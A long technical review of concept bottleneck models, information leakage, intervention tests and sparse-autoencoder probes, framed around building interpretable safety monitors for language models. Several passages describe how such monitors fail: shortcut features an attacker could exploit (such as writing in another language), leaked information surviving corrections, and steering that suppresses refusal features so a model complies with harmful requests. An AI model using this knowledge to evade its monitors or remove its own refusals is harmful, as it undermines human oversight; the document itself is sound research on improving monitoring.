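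Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee X-rays and retrained the model with one clinical finding at a time instead of ten. The jointly trained models predicted the arthritis grade with a root-mean-square error of 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they got with all ten findings. A readout given the finding's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint models must have been passing extra information about the grade through a unit that was supposed to report only that finding. Sequentially trained models beat the readout given the true value by at most 0.09, so joint training caused most of the leakage here.

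Margeloiu and colleagues also checked which parts of a bird photo the concept values depended on, using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened even with independent training, so it looks like a shortcut in the concept predictor rather than leakage from the task. The evidence is weak, though, because the group suspected that saliency methods may not suit concept models.

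A locality test is more direct: it changes a part of the input that a concept should not depend on and checks whether the concept's value changes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) cites a locality study by Raman and colleagues among those showing that many CBMs do not work as intended.

### Models that ordinary metrics cannot tell apart

To find out what causes leakage, Parisini and colleagues used three synthetic datasets in which they controlled how the label depended on the concepts. TabularToy has seven numerical inputs, three binary concepts and a binary label. dSprites contains images of black-and-white shapes, with five concepts and eight classes. 3dshapes contains images of coloured objects in a room, with six concepts and twelve classes.

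They compared models by an intervention score:

S_int = A_ref − A_own

A_own is the accuracy of the model's own readout when it receives the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. A_ref is the accuracy of a readout of the same form trained on the true concepts. Subtracting A_own from A_ref, rather than from perfect accuracy, accounts for tasks that this kind of readout could not solve even with perfect concepts. A score of zero means that the model's readout is as accurate on true concepts as the one trained on them.

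They then picked pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Concept values and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
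| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The most striking result comes from the 3dshapes pair, in which both models predict every concept and class correctly. When given the true concepts, however, the second model's readout gets only about a third of the classes right. It had learned to depend on other information in the predicted concept values, which concept and class accuracy alone would not have revealed.

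Parisini and colleagues treat a bad S_int score as proof of leakage, but warn that a good score does not rule leakage out. Even a bad score could have another explanation. A readout that has only received intermediate values like 0.3 and 0.7 may misbehave when given 0 and 1, even if the intermediate values carried no information beyond the concept.

The mutual-information scores CTL and ICL are useful here because rescaling a value does not change its mutual information with the label. They also indicated more leakage in the second model of each pair. Across the 60 or 70 models trained on each dataset, the correlation with S_int was 0.54 to 0.84 for CTL and 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains small networks to predict each concept from the values of the others. It was too noisy to distinguish the two models in each pair, and its scores were substantial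 even for hard models, which cannot leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition.

### Four causes of leakage

Weak concept supervision was the expected cause of leakage, and leakage did fall as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. At very high values of λ, leakage on 3dshapes rose again. On TabularToy with λ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs got above 90% task accuracy.

The second cause was concept values that can hold more information than a yes or no. Logits leaked more than probabilities at their best settings, and raising λ helped logits less.

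To study missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues removed one of the three concepts from TabularToy, two of the five from dSprites and two of the six from 3dshapes. This lowered the accuracy of the best readout of the remaining true concepts from 100% to 79%, 75% and 66%, respectively. They trained models at three levels of concept supervision on each dataset, and leakage was higher with the incomplete list in 8 of the 9 comparisons. Task accuracy fell with strong supervision but barely changed with weak supervision, because leakage made up for the missing concepts.

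The last cause of leakage was a readout too simple for the task. When the labels were changed so that a linear readout of the true concepts would do badly, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. Strong concept supervision was generally not enough to prevent it. On 3dshapes, a linear readout of the true concepts reached 86% accuracy, but a jointly trained model with a linear readout reached 99.8%. Its readout was still a weighted sum that anyone could inspect, but the rest of the calculation had moved into the concept values.

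TabularToy is a doubtful example of this last cause. The paper defines the new label as 1 when the third concept and at least one of the other two are present. A weighted sum can express that rule exactly: c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3. The linear readout's reported accuracy of 69% therefore probably reflects how it was trained, not a limit of linear readouts. The two image datasets provide better evidence.

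Safety monitors normally lack some concepts and use simple linear readouts, but some policies can't be expressed by a linear readout. Suppose a monitor has four features: "names a pathogen", "names a medicine", "asks how to make an aerosol" and "asks for a fatal dose". Suppose also that its policy treats pathogen plus aerosol and medicine plus fatal dose as dangerous, but allows medicine plus aerosol, as a question about inhalers, and pathogen plus fatal dose, as a textbook question. The two dangerous pairs together use the same four features as the two harmless pairs, so their scores add up to the same total. No weights can therefore put both dangerous pairs above a threshold and both harmless pairs below it.

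Joint training can get around this by changing the concept values, but a frozen SAE can't adapt this way. The same two conditions should therefore cause less leakage but more errors in an SAE monitor than in these jointly trained models. This is an inference from how the two are built, since Parisini and colleagues did not test SAEs.

### Birds with the wrong crown

A concept value can also fail by tracking something that usually accompanies the concept, a problem that has little to do with leakage. In the standard bird dataset, annotators' marks for single photos are noisy, so CBMs usually train on one list of attributes per species, decided by majority vote. Every photo of a blue jay is labelled "blue crown", whether or not the crown is visible. A network can therefore get these labels right by recognising the species and outputting that species' list. For 17 attributes that Bader and colleagues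 examined, the marks on individual photos agreed with the species label only 57.5% of the time.

Bader and colleagues' benchmark, SUB, consists of generated photos of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given such a prompt, image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel from the same starting noise, one of a blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the two images wherever they were similar, then let them diverge. A vision-language model selected the best 50 of 500 images for each combination of bird and attribute, and people checked samples. The benchmark contains 38,400 images covering 33 species and 768 combinations.

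The table shows how often each model reported the new attribute, how often it still reported the replaced one, and how accurate it was on ordinary photos for the attributes used in SUB.

| | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported | Accuracy on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
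| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The figure for people on ordinary photos is low because it measures how often marks on single photos match the majority for the species.

Every CBM that Bader and colleagues tested found the new attribute less than half the time. They stress that this is worse than a coin flip, but it is weak evidence on its own, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a model that always answers "absent" would score zero. The model with separate networks did almost exactly that. The comparison between the first two columns is more damaging, because both standard CBMs reported the old attribute more often than the one in the picture. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector, did better on this comparison. Parisini and colleagues found that such models leak heavily, so a model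 can leak a lot and still track the image better than other models.

Safety data would have the same flaw if every prompt from one source received the same concept labels. A monitor could then learn to recognise the source instead of the concepts and still have high concept accuracy on held-out prompts from those sources.

### When the readout hides bad concepts

Annotating concepts is expensive, so many researchers now use post-hoc CBMs. These models keep an existing network frozen, learn a direction in its activations for each concept, and train a readout on the resulting values. The concept labels come from another dataset or from a vision-language model. The design closely resembles a monitor built on named directions in a language model's activations.

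In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, popular methods with named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. This is because if the activations vary in only m independent directions, projecting them onto m random directions almost always keeps enough information to reconstruct them, so the readout can undo the projection. A probe limited to 16 features is much less exposed to this problem than one with several hundred. Random features would still be a useful baseline for either, and they would take little compute.

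One experiment tested whether the named concepts were right, using drawings of single objects from 36 classes that differ in shape, colour and texture. It compared the learned readout with an ideal one that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Source of the concept directions | Concept accuracy | Learned readout | Ideal readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
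| Images of a different kind, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned readout was nearly perfect in every row because it had adapted to whatever the values contained. The ideal readout needs each value to represent the concept it is named after, and with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, it did barely better than guessing (0.03). The concept accuracy of 0.85 in that row is misleading. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but a model that rarely reports a concept still gets high accuracy if most images don't contain it.

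The third row shows that many wrong labels can be harmless. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for this. If c̃ is the label used in training, c the true one and f_j the j-th activation, then training still finds the right direction when

E[(c̃ − c) · f_j] = 0 for every j

This means the labelling errors must be unrelated to anything in the activations. Random slips come close enough to this in practice, but the errors of a labelling model that marks "boat" whenever it sees water do not. The same requirement applies to a safety monitor whose concept labels come from another language model. Counting wrong labels is not enough, because a few consistent errors could do more damage than many random ones.

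Leakage measures would not have detected these failures. The conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c) was between 0.004 and 0.005 for all four models trained on correct labels, although their concept errors on the task images ranged from zero to very large. The true concepts fully determine the class in these drawings, so the predicted concept values cannot add information about it. A monitor needs a separate check that each value tracks the concept it is named after.

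### Swapping encoders and readouts

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) propose a test that needs no specially made images in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several CBMs from different random starting points and connect the encoder of one to the readout of another. Accuracy should hardly change if "red" means red in both models, but it should collapse if each encoder and its readout have developed a code that other models don't share.

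On drawings of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, swapping did not reduce accuracy at λ = 1. It reduced accuracy from 100% to 26% at λ = 0.1, and from 99.6% to 20.5%, which is chance level, at λ = 0.01. Training one encoder with five readouts at once, each with a random fifth of the concept values blanked out, raised accuracy after swapping at λ = 0.1 to 49%. An encoder that must work with several readouts has less chance to develop a code that only one readout can use.

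The collapse was large, but checking concept accuracy would have revealed the problem in these models. Their concept values agreed with the true labels only 57% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 52% at λ = 0.01, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment did not include a model like the second one on 3dshapes, which is harder to catch because it has perfect concept accuracy despite severe leakage.

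On the real bird photos, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on these photos is mostly reliable, but the SUB results suggest otherwise. Encoders trained on the same species lists can all learn the same shortcut and remain interchangeable. The bird models in this test also used λ = 1, whereas Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their main joint model. The two papers may scale their losses differently, however.

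The set of encoders did help find doubtful concepts. For one photo of a groove-billed ani, the five encoders gave probabilities of grey legs ranging from 0.02 to 0.99, and the model predicted the wrong species. Across the test photos, predictions were more often wrong where the encoders disagreed. A company could run the same check on a monitor by training several versions of its concept encoder.

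### Concept models for text

All of these experiments used images or synthetic data. Concept bottlenecks for text exist, but their evaluations have focused on other questions. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) describes one that comes close to a safety monitor, since one of its tasks is to detect toxic comments. Small modules attached to several layers of a language model produce concept values, and the classifier sees only those values. The modules train on the final task without concept labels, with penalties that encourage them to use few values and avoid duplicates. Other language models then name each concept based on the texts that activate it.

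This design allows more leakage than an SAE monitor. The task shapes the concept values directly, as in a joint CBM, but no annotations specify what each value means. On toxic comments, the design reached an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.973 for the same language model without a bottleneck.

Ranjbar and colleagues mainly tested how predictions change when the most influential concept values are set to zero, and did not measure leakage. Zeroing these values lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 for the same number of random values. As they point out, this shows that the classifier uses the values, but not that the values are named correctly. In their experiment on classifying emotions, a control model trained without the extra penalties had a larger gap between targeted and random removal (0.37, against 0.28 with the penalties), although its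 values were more redundant.

They also compared their model, Gated Concept Adapters, with Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLM), by Sun and colleagues, on sorting news articles into four topics. CB-LLM, which starts from concepts generated for each topic, was right 94.5% of the time, against 94.8% for an ordinary language model. It scored much higher than Gated Concept Adapters on "purity", a measure of how well concepts line up with topics (0.82 against 0.51). Purity is not a test for leakage either, because a concept value that copied the topic label would line up with it perfectly.

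The toxicity experiment contains direct evidence about a shortcut. Toxicity classifiers often react to the mere mention of a group, such as a religion or nationality. When Ranjbar and colleagues swapped one group for another in a comment, the concept model's toxicity score (a logit) changed by 0.45 on average, so the bottleneck had not removed the shortcut. They then froze the model and trained a small set of multipliers on its concept values, which reduced the average change to 0.24. The corrected model was better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't (AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.934), but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't (AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.951). A deployed monitor with this weakness would miss more of the abuse aimed at those groups.

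## Intervention experiments: does correcting a concept change the decision

A reviewer who corrects a wrong concept value expects the decision to improve. To test this, researchers replace a trained concept model's predicted values with the annotators' values, one concept at a time across a whole test set, and measure the accuracy of the final answer after each replacement. A plot of accuracy against the number of replaced concepts is called an intervention curve.

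### How to read an intervention curve

The curve starts at the model's accuracy without corrections. In a CBM with one number per concept, it ends at the readout's accuracy on the true concepts, whatever the order of corrections. Parisini and colleagues pick the next concept at random for each example. On the bird photos, researchers usually correct related concepts together, such as all the possible wing colours.

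If the readout depends on the concepts, the curve rises, because each correction removes an error. A flat curve means that the readout mostly doesn't depend on the corrected values, unless there was nothing to fix. A falling curve means that the model gets worse as its concept values are corrected, so the readout must have been using something in the original values that the true ones lack.

In the coin example from the theory section, a decision tree could read the label from the last digit of the concept value. Correcting the concept turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 0, and 0.8 and 0.9 into 1, which removes the digit that encoded the label. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, even though every concept value was already on the correct side of 0.5.

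Like the intervention score S_int, an intervention curve can point to leakage but can't rule it out. The curve can rise despite leakage if correcting wrong concepts adds more accuracy than erasing the leaked information removes. A correction also exposes only the leaks it overwrites. If the leaked information is elsewhere, the readout keeps it and the curve can rise throughout.

### Vectors that survive a correction

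Concept embedding models (CEMs) were built in a way that makes this second case normal. A CEM computes two vectors from the input for each concept, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", often with 16 entries each. It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to the readout:

ĉ = p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, so the readout receives ĉ⁺ or ĉ⁻ alone, but both vectors still depend on the input. Two requests that a reviewer has marked "names a pathogen" would get different vectors, and the difference can encode any information that helps predict the label. CEMs usually train with random corrections, typically replacing a quarter of the probabilities with the true values, so that the readout learns to respond to corrections.

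A CEM's extra room helps when the concept list is too short. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with only a quarter of the usual concept groups, a CEM identified the species in 74.4% of bird photos, compared with 56.5% for a joint CBM that passes on one probability per concept. The paper then examines what happens to such a model when the inputs change.

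### Leakage poisoning

The experiments used concept models trained on clean images and tested on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A person can still recognise most concepts in these images, so corrections ought to help. The datasets were the bird photos, photos of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, celebrity faces with six attributes, and CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts labelled by a vision-language model. The bird and animal datasets also had incomplete versions, with 25% and 10% of their concepts.

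With every concept corrected, the ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because constants had replaced all the concept values and nothing from the noisy image was left. The CEM was still much less accurate on noisy images. The leaked content in its vectors had survived the corrections, and the noise had turned it into something the readout had never received in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

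They also propose a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set S of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only the true values of those concepts:

accuracy after correcting S ≥ E[P(y | c_S)]

Here P(y | c_S) is the probability of the right answer given the corrected concepts, and E averages over examples. The standard requires only that a reviewer who corrects a monitor do no worse than one who ignores the monitor and judges from the same concepts alone. Most of the models that let extra information through failed to meet it on noisy images.

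Their remedy is a model called MixCEM, which splits each vector into a part that is the same for every input and a residual that depends on the input x. For "present", the vector is

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x)

and "absent" works the same way. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, so the model uses less of the residual when it is less sure of the concept. At p = 0.99 it keeps 92% of the residual, at p = 0.95 it keeps 71%, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. This works because noise made the concept predictions less certain. Training also drops residuals at random, and penalizes wrong answers when the readout has only the constant parts and the true concepts.

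On clean images, MixCEM was at most about two points less accurate than the best concept model. On noisy images, its accuracy under corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's and up to about 41% higher than that of IntCEM, a CEM variant with an extra training loss for interventions. Both maximums were on the animal photos with a tenth of the concepts. MixCEM also mostly met the minimum standard, but it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to unreliable concept labels, which would be a concern for a monitor whose labels come from another language model.

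Without corrections, MixCEM prevented only a small part of the accuracy loss that noise caused on the incomplete bird task. With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM was right 29.7% of the time and the CEM 24.1%, compared with about 74% for both on clean photos.

The gate also depends on concept predictions becoming uncertain when something is wrong with the input. Specks on a photo have this effect, but a harmful request in an unfamiliar style might still get a confident prediction on every concept, and the residual would then pass through almost unchanged. All the experiments used images, so they don't show how often this would happen with text.

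A sparse-feature probe is not exposed to this form of leakage poisoning, because each feature is a single number and overwriting it removes everything it carried. The problem would return if a developer added a channel from the raw activations to make up for missing features, which is tempting when the probe misses too much.

### The dispute over concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues go further than the poisoning result and argue that CEMs are not interpretable at all. They trained CEMs on their three synthetic datasets over a range of settings for concept supervision and for random corrections during training. The concepts were yes-or-no, so if the vectors for a concept represented only that concept, they should have formed two clusters, one for each value. Instead, at every setting tested, the vectors had a finer structure that followed the task label.

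Stronger concept supervision did not help. It made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts, even though the concepts in these datasets were almost unrelated. Leakage in the probabilities p fell, so someone who checked only those would have concluded that the model was leaking less, when leakage was increasing in the vectors that the readout uses.

Part of what Parisini and colleagues measured is legitimate, because true concepts also carry information about the label. They subtract that information in their CTL score but could not do so here, because estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. The clusters are harder to attribute to legitimate information.

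Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the 2022 paper that introduced CEMs, does not deny that they leak. The reply is that a model with an incomplete concept list has to leak if it is to be accurate, and that the leak does no harm if it stays separate from the concepts. To make this precise, he splits each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i that an intervention changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

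- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals R contain everything the input X reveals about the label Y beyond the true concepts C.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). The part that an intervention changes adds as much about the label as the true concept would. The subscript −i means "all the other concepts".

Localization rules out a residual that already contains the whole answer. With such a residual, C̄_i would add nothing, so the left side would be zero and correcting the concept would be pointless.

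Taken literally, the condition also rules out some cases that look ideal. Suppose a request is harmful exactly when it both names a pathogen and asks for instructions, and each of these is true of half of all requests, independently of the other. The list contains only the pathogen concept, and the residual contains only "asks for instructions". The list and the residual share no information, yet the left side is 0.5 bits and the right side 0.31, because a pathogen's name is more informative once we know the user wants instructions. The definition needs some repair for policies that depend on combinations of concepts, as many safety policies do.

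### Training a model to accept corrections

Localization is hard to optimise directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a simpler penalty to training:

L_int = E[L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

The notation g(x | C := c) means the encoder's output after someone has set every concept to its true value. L_int is thus the ordinary loss on the final answer, measured with all the concepts corrected. If interventions change only the concept part, the lowest loss a good enough readout can reach is

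H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change the first term on the right, so lowering the loss means putting more information about the label into the residual, which is the sufficiency condition. The derivation assumes localization instead of proving it. Espinosa Zarlenga bases this assumption on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. An encoder that has already stored a concept in one place gains little by storing it again elsewhere.

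The main test compared two models on the bird photos with 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM, which passes 500 unlabelled units to the readout alongside the concepts. The other was an independently trained CBM, whose readout learned only from true concepts.

| | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Mean concept AUROC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

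The hybrid's accuracy also rose with corrections. Accuracy did not rise at all for the same design without L_int, for joint CBMs with logits, or for CEMs trained without random corrections. On the complete list of 112 concepts, all of these models responded to corrections at least a little, so the short list was part of the problem.

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept training, assigned 22 of its units to the 22 concepts, and trained it with the L_int penalty. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the assigned units came to predict their concepts with a mean AUROC of 81%, so the penalty pushes concepts into the units being corrected.

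Training with L_int did not make every design respond well to corrections. With 9 of the 85 animal attributes, joint CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than the independent CBM before any corrections, but their accuracy dropped when corrections began. Each concept in these models is a single number, so correcting it erases the leaked information that had made them accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two readouts. On average, the independent CBM shared 4.31 of its top five with the hybrid, but only 2.01 with a hybrid trained without L_int. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45. He concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as the non-leaky model does.

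That is probably true of the concepts, but it leaves out the other 500 inputs. Many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid was 26 points more accurate on the same concept list, and most of that gain presumably came from unnamed units that the comparison leaves out.

For a safety monitor, the larger gap in the argument concerns shortcuts, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls a legitimate worry but does not try to address. The definition of benign leakage allows shortcuts. If no concept on the list concerns language, the earlier shortcut "is in English" is part of what the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts. Sufficiency requires the residual to carry that information, and training with L_int encourages this. The monitor could then respond well to every correction and still fail when an attacker writes in French, and a reviewer would find no named feature to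 delete.

The tests of L_int did not include a distribution shift, but the work on MixCEM has some evidence on shortcuts. It trained models on bird photos in which each species had its own kind of background, then tested them on photos without that link. With the complete concept list and no corrections, MixCEM did worse than a probabilistic CBM whose concept vectors are constant. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant vectors do better here because they block information unrelated to the concepts. With the short list, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than ten points once all concepts were corrected. So the design of the residual matters a lot, and having one may hurt performance when the list is already complete.

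How much leakage to accept depends on what the model is for. A bird-watching app that is right 73% of the time is better than one that is right 48% of the time, even if its explanations are partial. But a company that chose a feature bottleneck to know what its monitor relies on would, by accepting leakage, give up that knowledge for accuracy. If accuracy is its main goal, it already has the raw-activation probe.

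### Changing features inside a language model

Espinosa Zarlenga compares localization to the hope that each SAE feature responds to one concept, and sees steering with SAE features as a use of benign leakage. Steering differs from correcting a monitor. When a reviewer changes a feature's value in the readout, the flag changes but the language model does not. Steering changes the model's activations, and researchers then observe what the model writes. If the behaviour changes, the feature is at least connected to it. A feature that only accompanied the behaviour in the training data might be a shortcut.

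Supporters of SAEs expected interventions on sparse features to change the target behaviour more, and do less damage elsewhere, than dense steering, which shifts activations along a single direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested this on refusal in four open models. They compared SAE and dense interventions that changed the activations by the same amount, measuring how often the model then complied with harmful requests it had previously refused.

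The answer depended on what "the same amount" of change meant. The usual dense baseline spreads its change over all the model's layers, while the SAE intervention changes only one. Luo and colleagues therefore added a dense baseline confined to the SAE's layer, and another also confined to the directions of the selected SAE features. The table shows, for Gemma-2-9B, the compliance rate under the SAE intervention minus the rate under each baseline. A positive number means that the SAE intervention had more effect for the same amount of change.

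| Relative size of the change | Dense, all layers | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| about 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| about 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

All of these differences except the −0.006 are statistically significant. The SAE's advantage came from comparing a concentrated change with a diluted one, and it reversed when both were concentrated. The SAE beat the all-layer baseline by 0.30 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, and also did much better on Gemma-2-27B. But Luo and colleagues ran the fairer baselines only on Gemma-2-9B, so these results don't show whether the larger leads would hold against those baselines.

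Some apparent effects were not real compliance. The largest SAE intervention on Gemma-2-9B left only 31% of outputs coherent, and an automatic safety judge still marked some of the gibberish as unsafe. A person checked 30 of these outputs and found no meaningful harmful content. For the largest intervention on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, harmful compliance was 47.7% according to one judge but 0.8% according to another that checks whether the text does what the user asked. The two judges agreed much more closely on the dense interventions, and on the SAE interventions in the larger models. The SAE interventions also lowered the 2B model's score on a test of school mathematics by 44 to 50 points more than dense interventions of equal size.

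The results differed again when the aim was to make the model safer. Gemma-2-9B initially complied with 91% of the harmful requests in this test. Strengthening refusal with the dense method reduced compliance to 30% and lowered the mathematics score by about 3 points. Strengthening refusal-related SAE features to the same level lowered the score by 19 points.

The most relevant result for sparse-feature monitors may be that switching off one refusal feature changed the compliance rate by 4 points at most, and by less than 0.2 points on average. Sizeable effects needed hundreds of features, far more than the 16 a person can comfortably read. If refusal is typical, a short list of features may describe a behaviour reasonably well while including only a small part of what produces it.

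### Detecting a property and controlling it

The direction that best detects a property need not be the one that controls it, so none of this favors raw-activation probes by default. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

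One detecting direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, was nearly perpendicular to the direction that produces refusals, at an angle of about 83 degrees. Adding another detecting direction, computed from the average difference in activations, to the activations led the model to make up more answers rather than fewer. Amplifying an SAE feature up to 50 times left refusals unchanged, even though the feature fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones.

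The opposite happened with output format. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in extra formatting marks. One direction detected this behavior, and adding that same direction removed it in every test.

The angle between the detecting and refusal directions has limited meaning, because there is no single detecting direction to measure from. Two directions that both detected the invented names almost perfectly were also about 83 degrees apart. Galeone and colleagues found a similar angle in four models, including one that always refused such questions, and they conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Their samples were also small. Steering with the detecting direction turned 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 hard questions, but they compared this with no intervention rather than with the unturned direction, so the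 benefit of the turn is unclear.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained one probe for a model's tendency to use tools and another for its attitude to risk, both on features from the same SAE. The two probes predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795). Steering with the tool-use probe changed the model's behaviour, while steering with the risk probe only suppressed activity without redirecting it. The risk probe was therefore not causal, even though it read SAE features instead of raw activations.

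*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes that detect how errors spread through a model's written reasoning. Across 11,556 generated texts, adding a single probe direction had no more effect than adding a random one. Using eight directions at once changed the behaviour in 14 of 57 cases of one type, so control of the behaviour may be partly spread over several directions.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. For a small step along a direction v, they write the change in how strongly the model expresses a concept as a product:

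effect ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

J describes how small changes in the activations alter the scores of possible next tokens, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are weighted by each token's current probability. The first factor, capacity, is large if the later layers react to the step at all. Responsiveness, σ(r), is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely in the current context or already almost certain. The correlation, called alignment, shows whether the step raises the scores of those tokens relative to others.

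Training a probe optimizes for none of these properties, only for a direction along which examples with and without the concept differ, even if the later layers don't use it. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical. A direction that steers the model in one conversation may therefore have little effect in another.

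A monitor doesn't have to control the model, so a signal can be a good warning even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. But the model can then produce the same behaviour without the signal, and high accuracy on familiar data doesn't rule this out. Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only directions with a large downstream effect. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. They did not test whether these probes detect concepts more reliably on unfamiliar data, which would be needed to justify the lower accuracy in a monitor.

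## Benchmarks against raw-activation probes

Anyone who can train a sparse-feature probe can also train a raw-activation probe, in fewer steps. A sparse-feature probe is therefore worth using only if it is about as accurate, or if its interpretability justifies some loss of accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 tasks, using features from sparse autoencoders. They hoped that sparse-feature probes would be more accurate at least where training data were too scarce or unreliable for a raw-activation probe to find the right weights.

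All the tasks are yes-or-no questions about a text of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. A few resemble content moderation (toxic messages, hate speech, spam), but none is specifically about whether a user is seeking dangerous information.

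The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and the public Gemma Scope SAEs. The probes on raw activations used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each method was tuned over up to ten settings. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

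### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

An easy way to make SAE probes look good is to train many of them and report the best test score, because with enough attempts one will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They first picked the raw-activation method with the highest AUROC on validation data, which they had set aside from training, and recorded its AUROC on the test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The benefit of having SAE probes is

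gain = test AUROC of the pick with SAE probes available − test AUROC of the pick without them

The gain from adding SAE probes to the candidates can be negative. Suppose the best raw probe scores 0.92 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.89. A developer choosing based on validation scores would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on test data.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The procedure could account for part of the fall, since every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky validation score. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best baseline when the two were compared directly.

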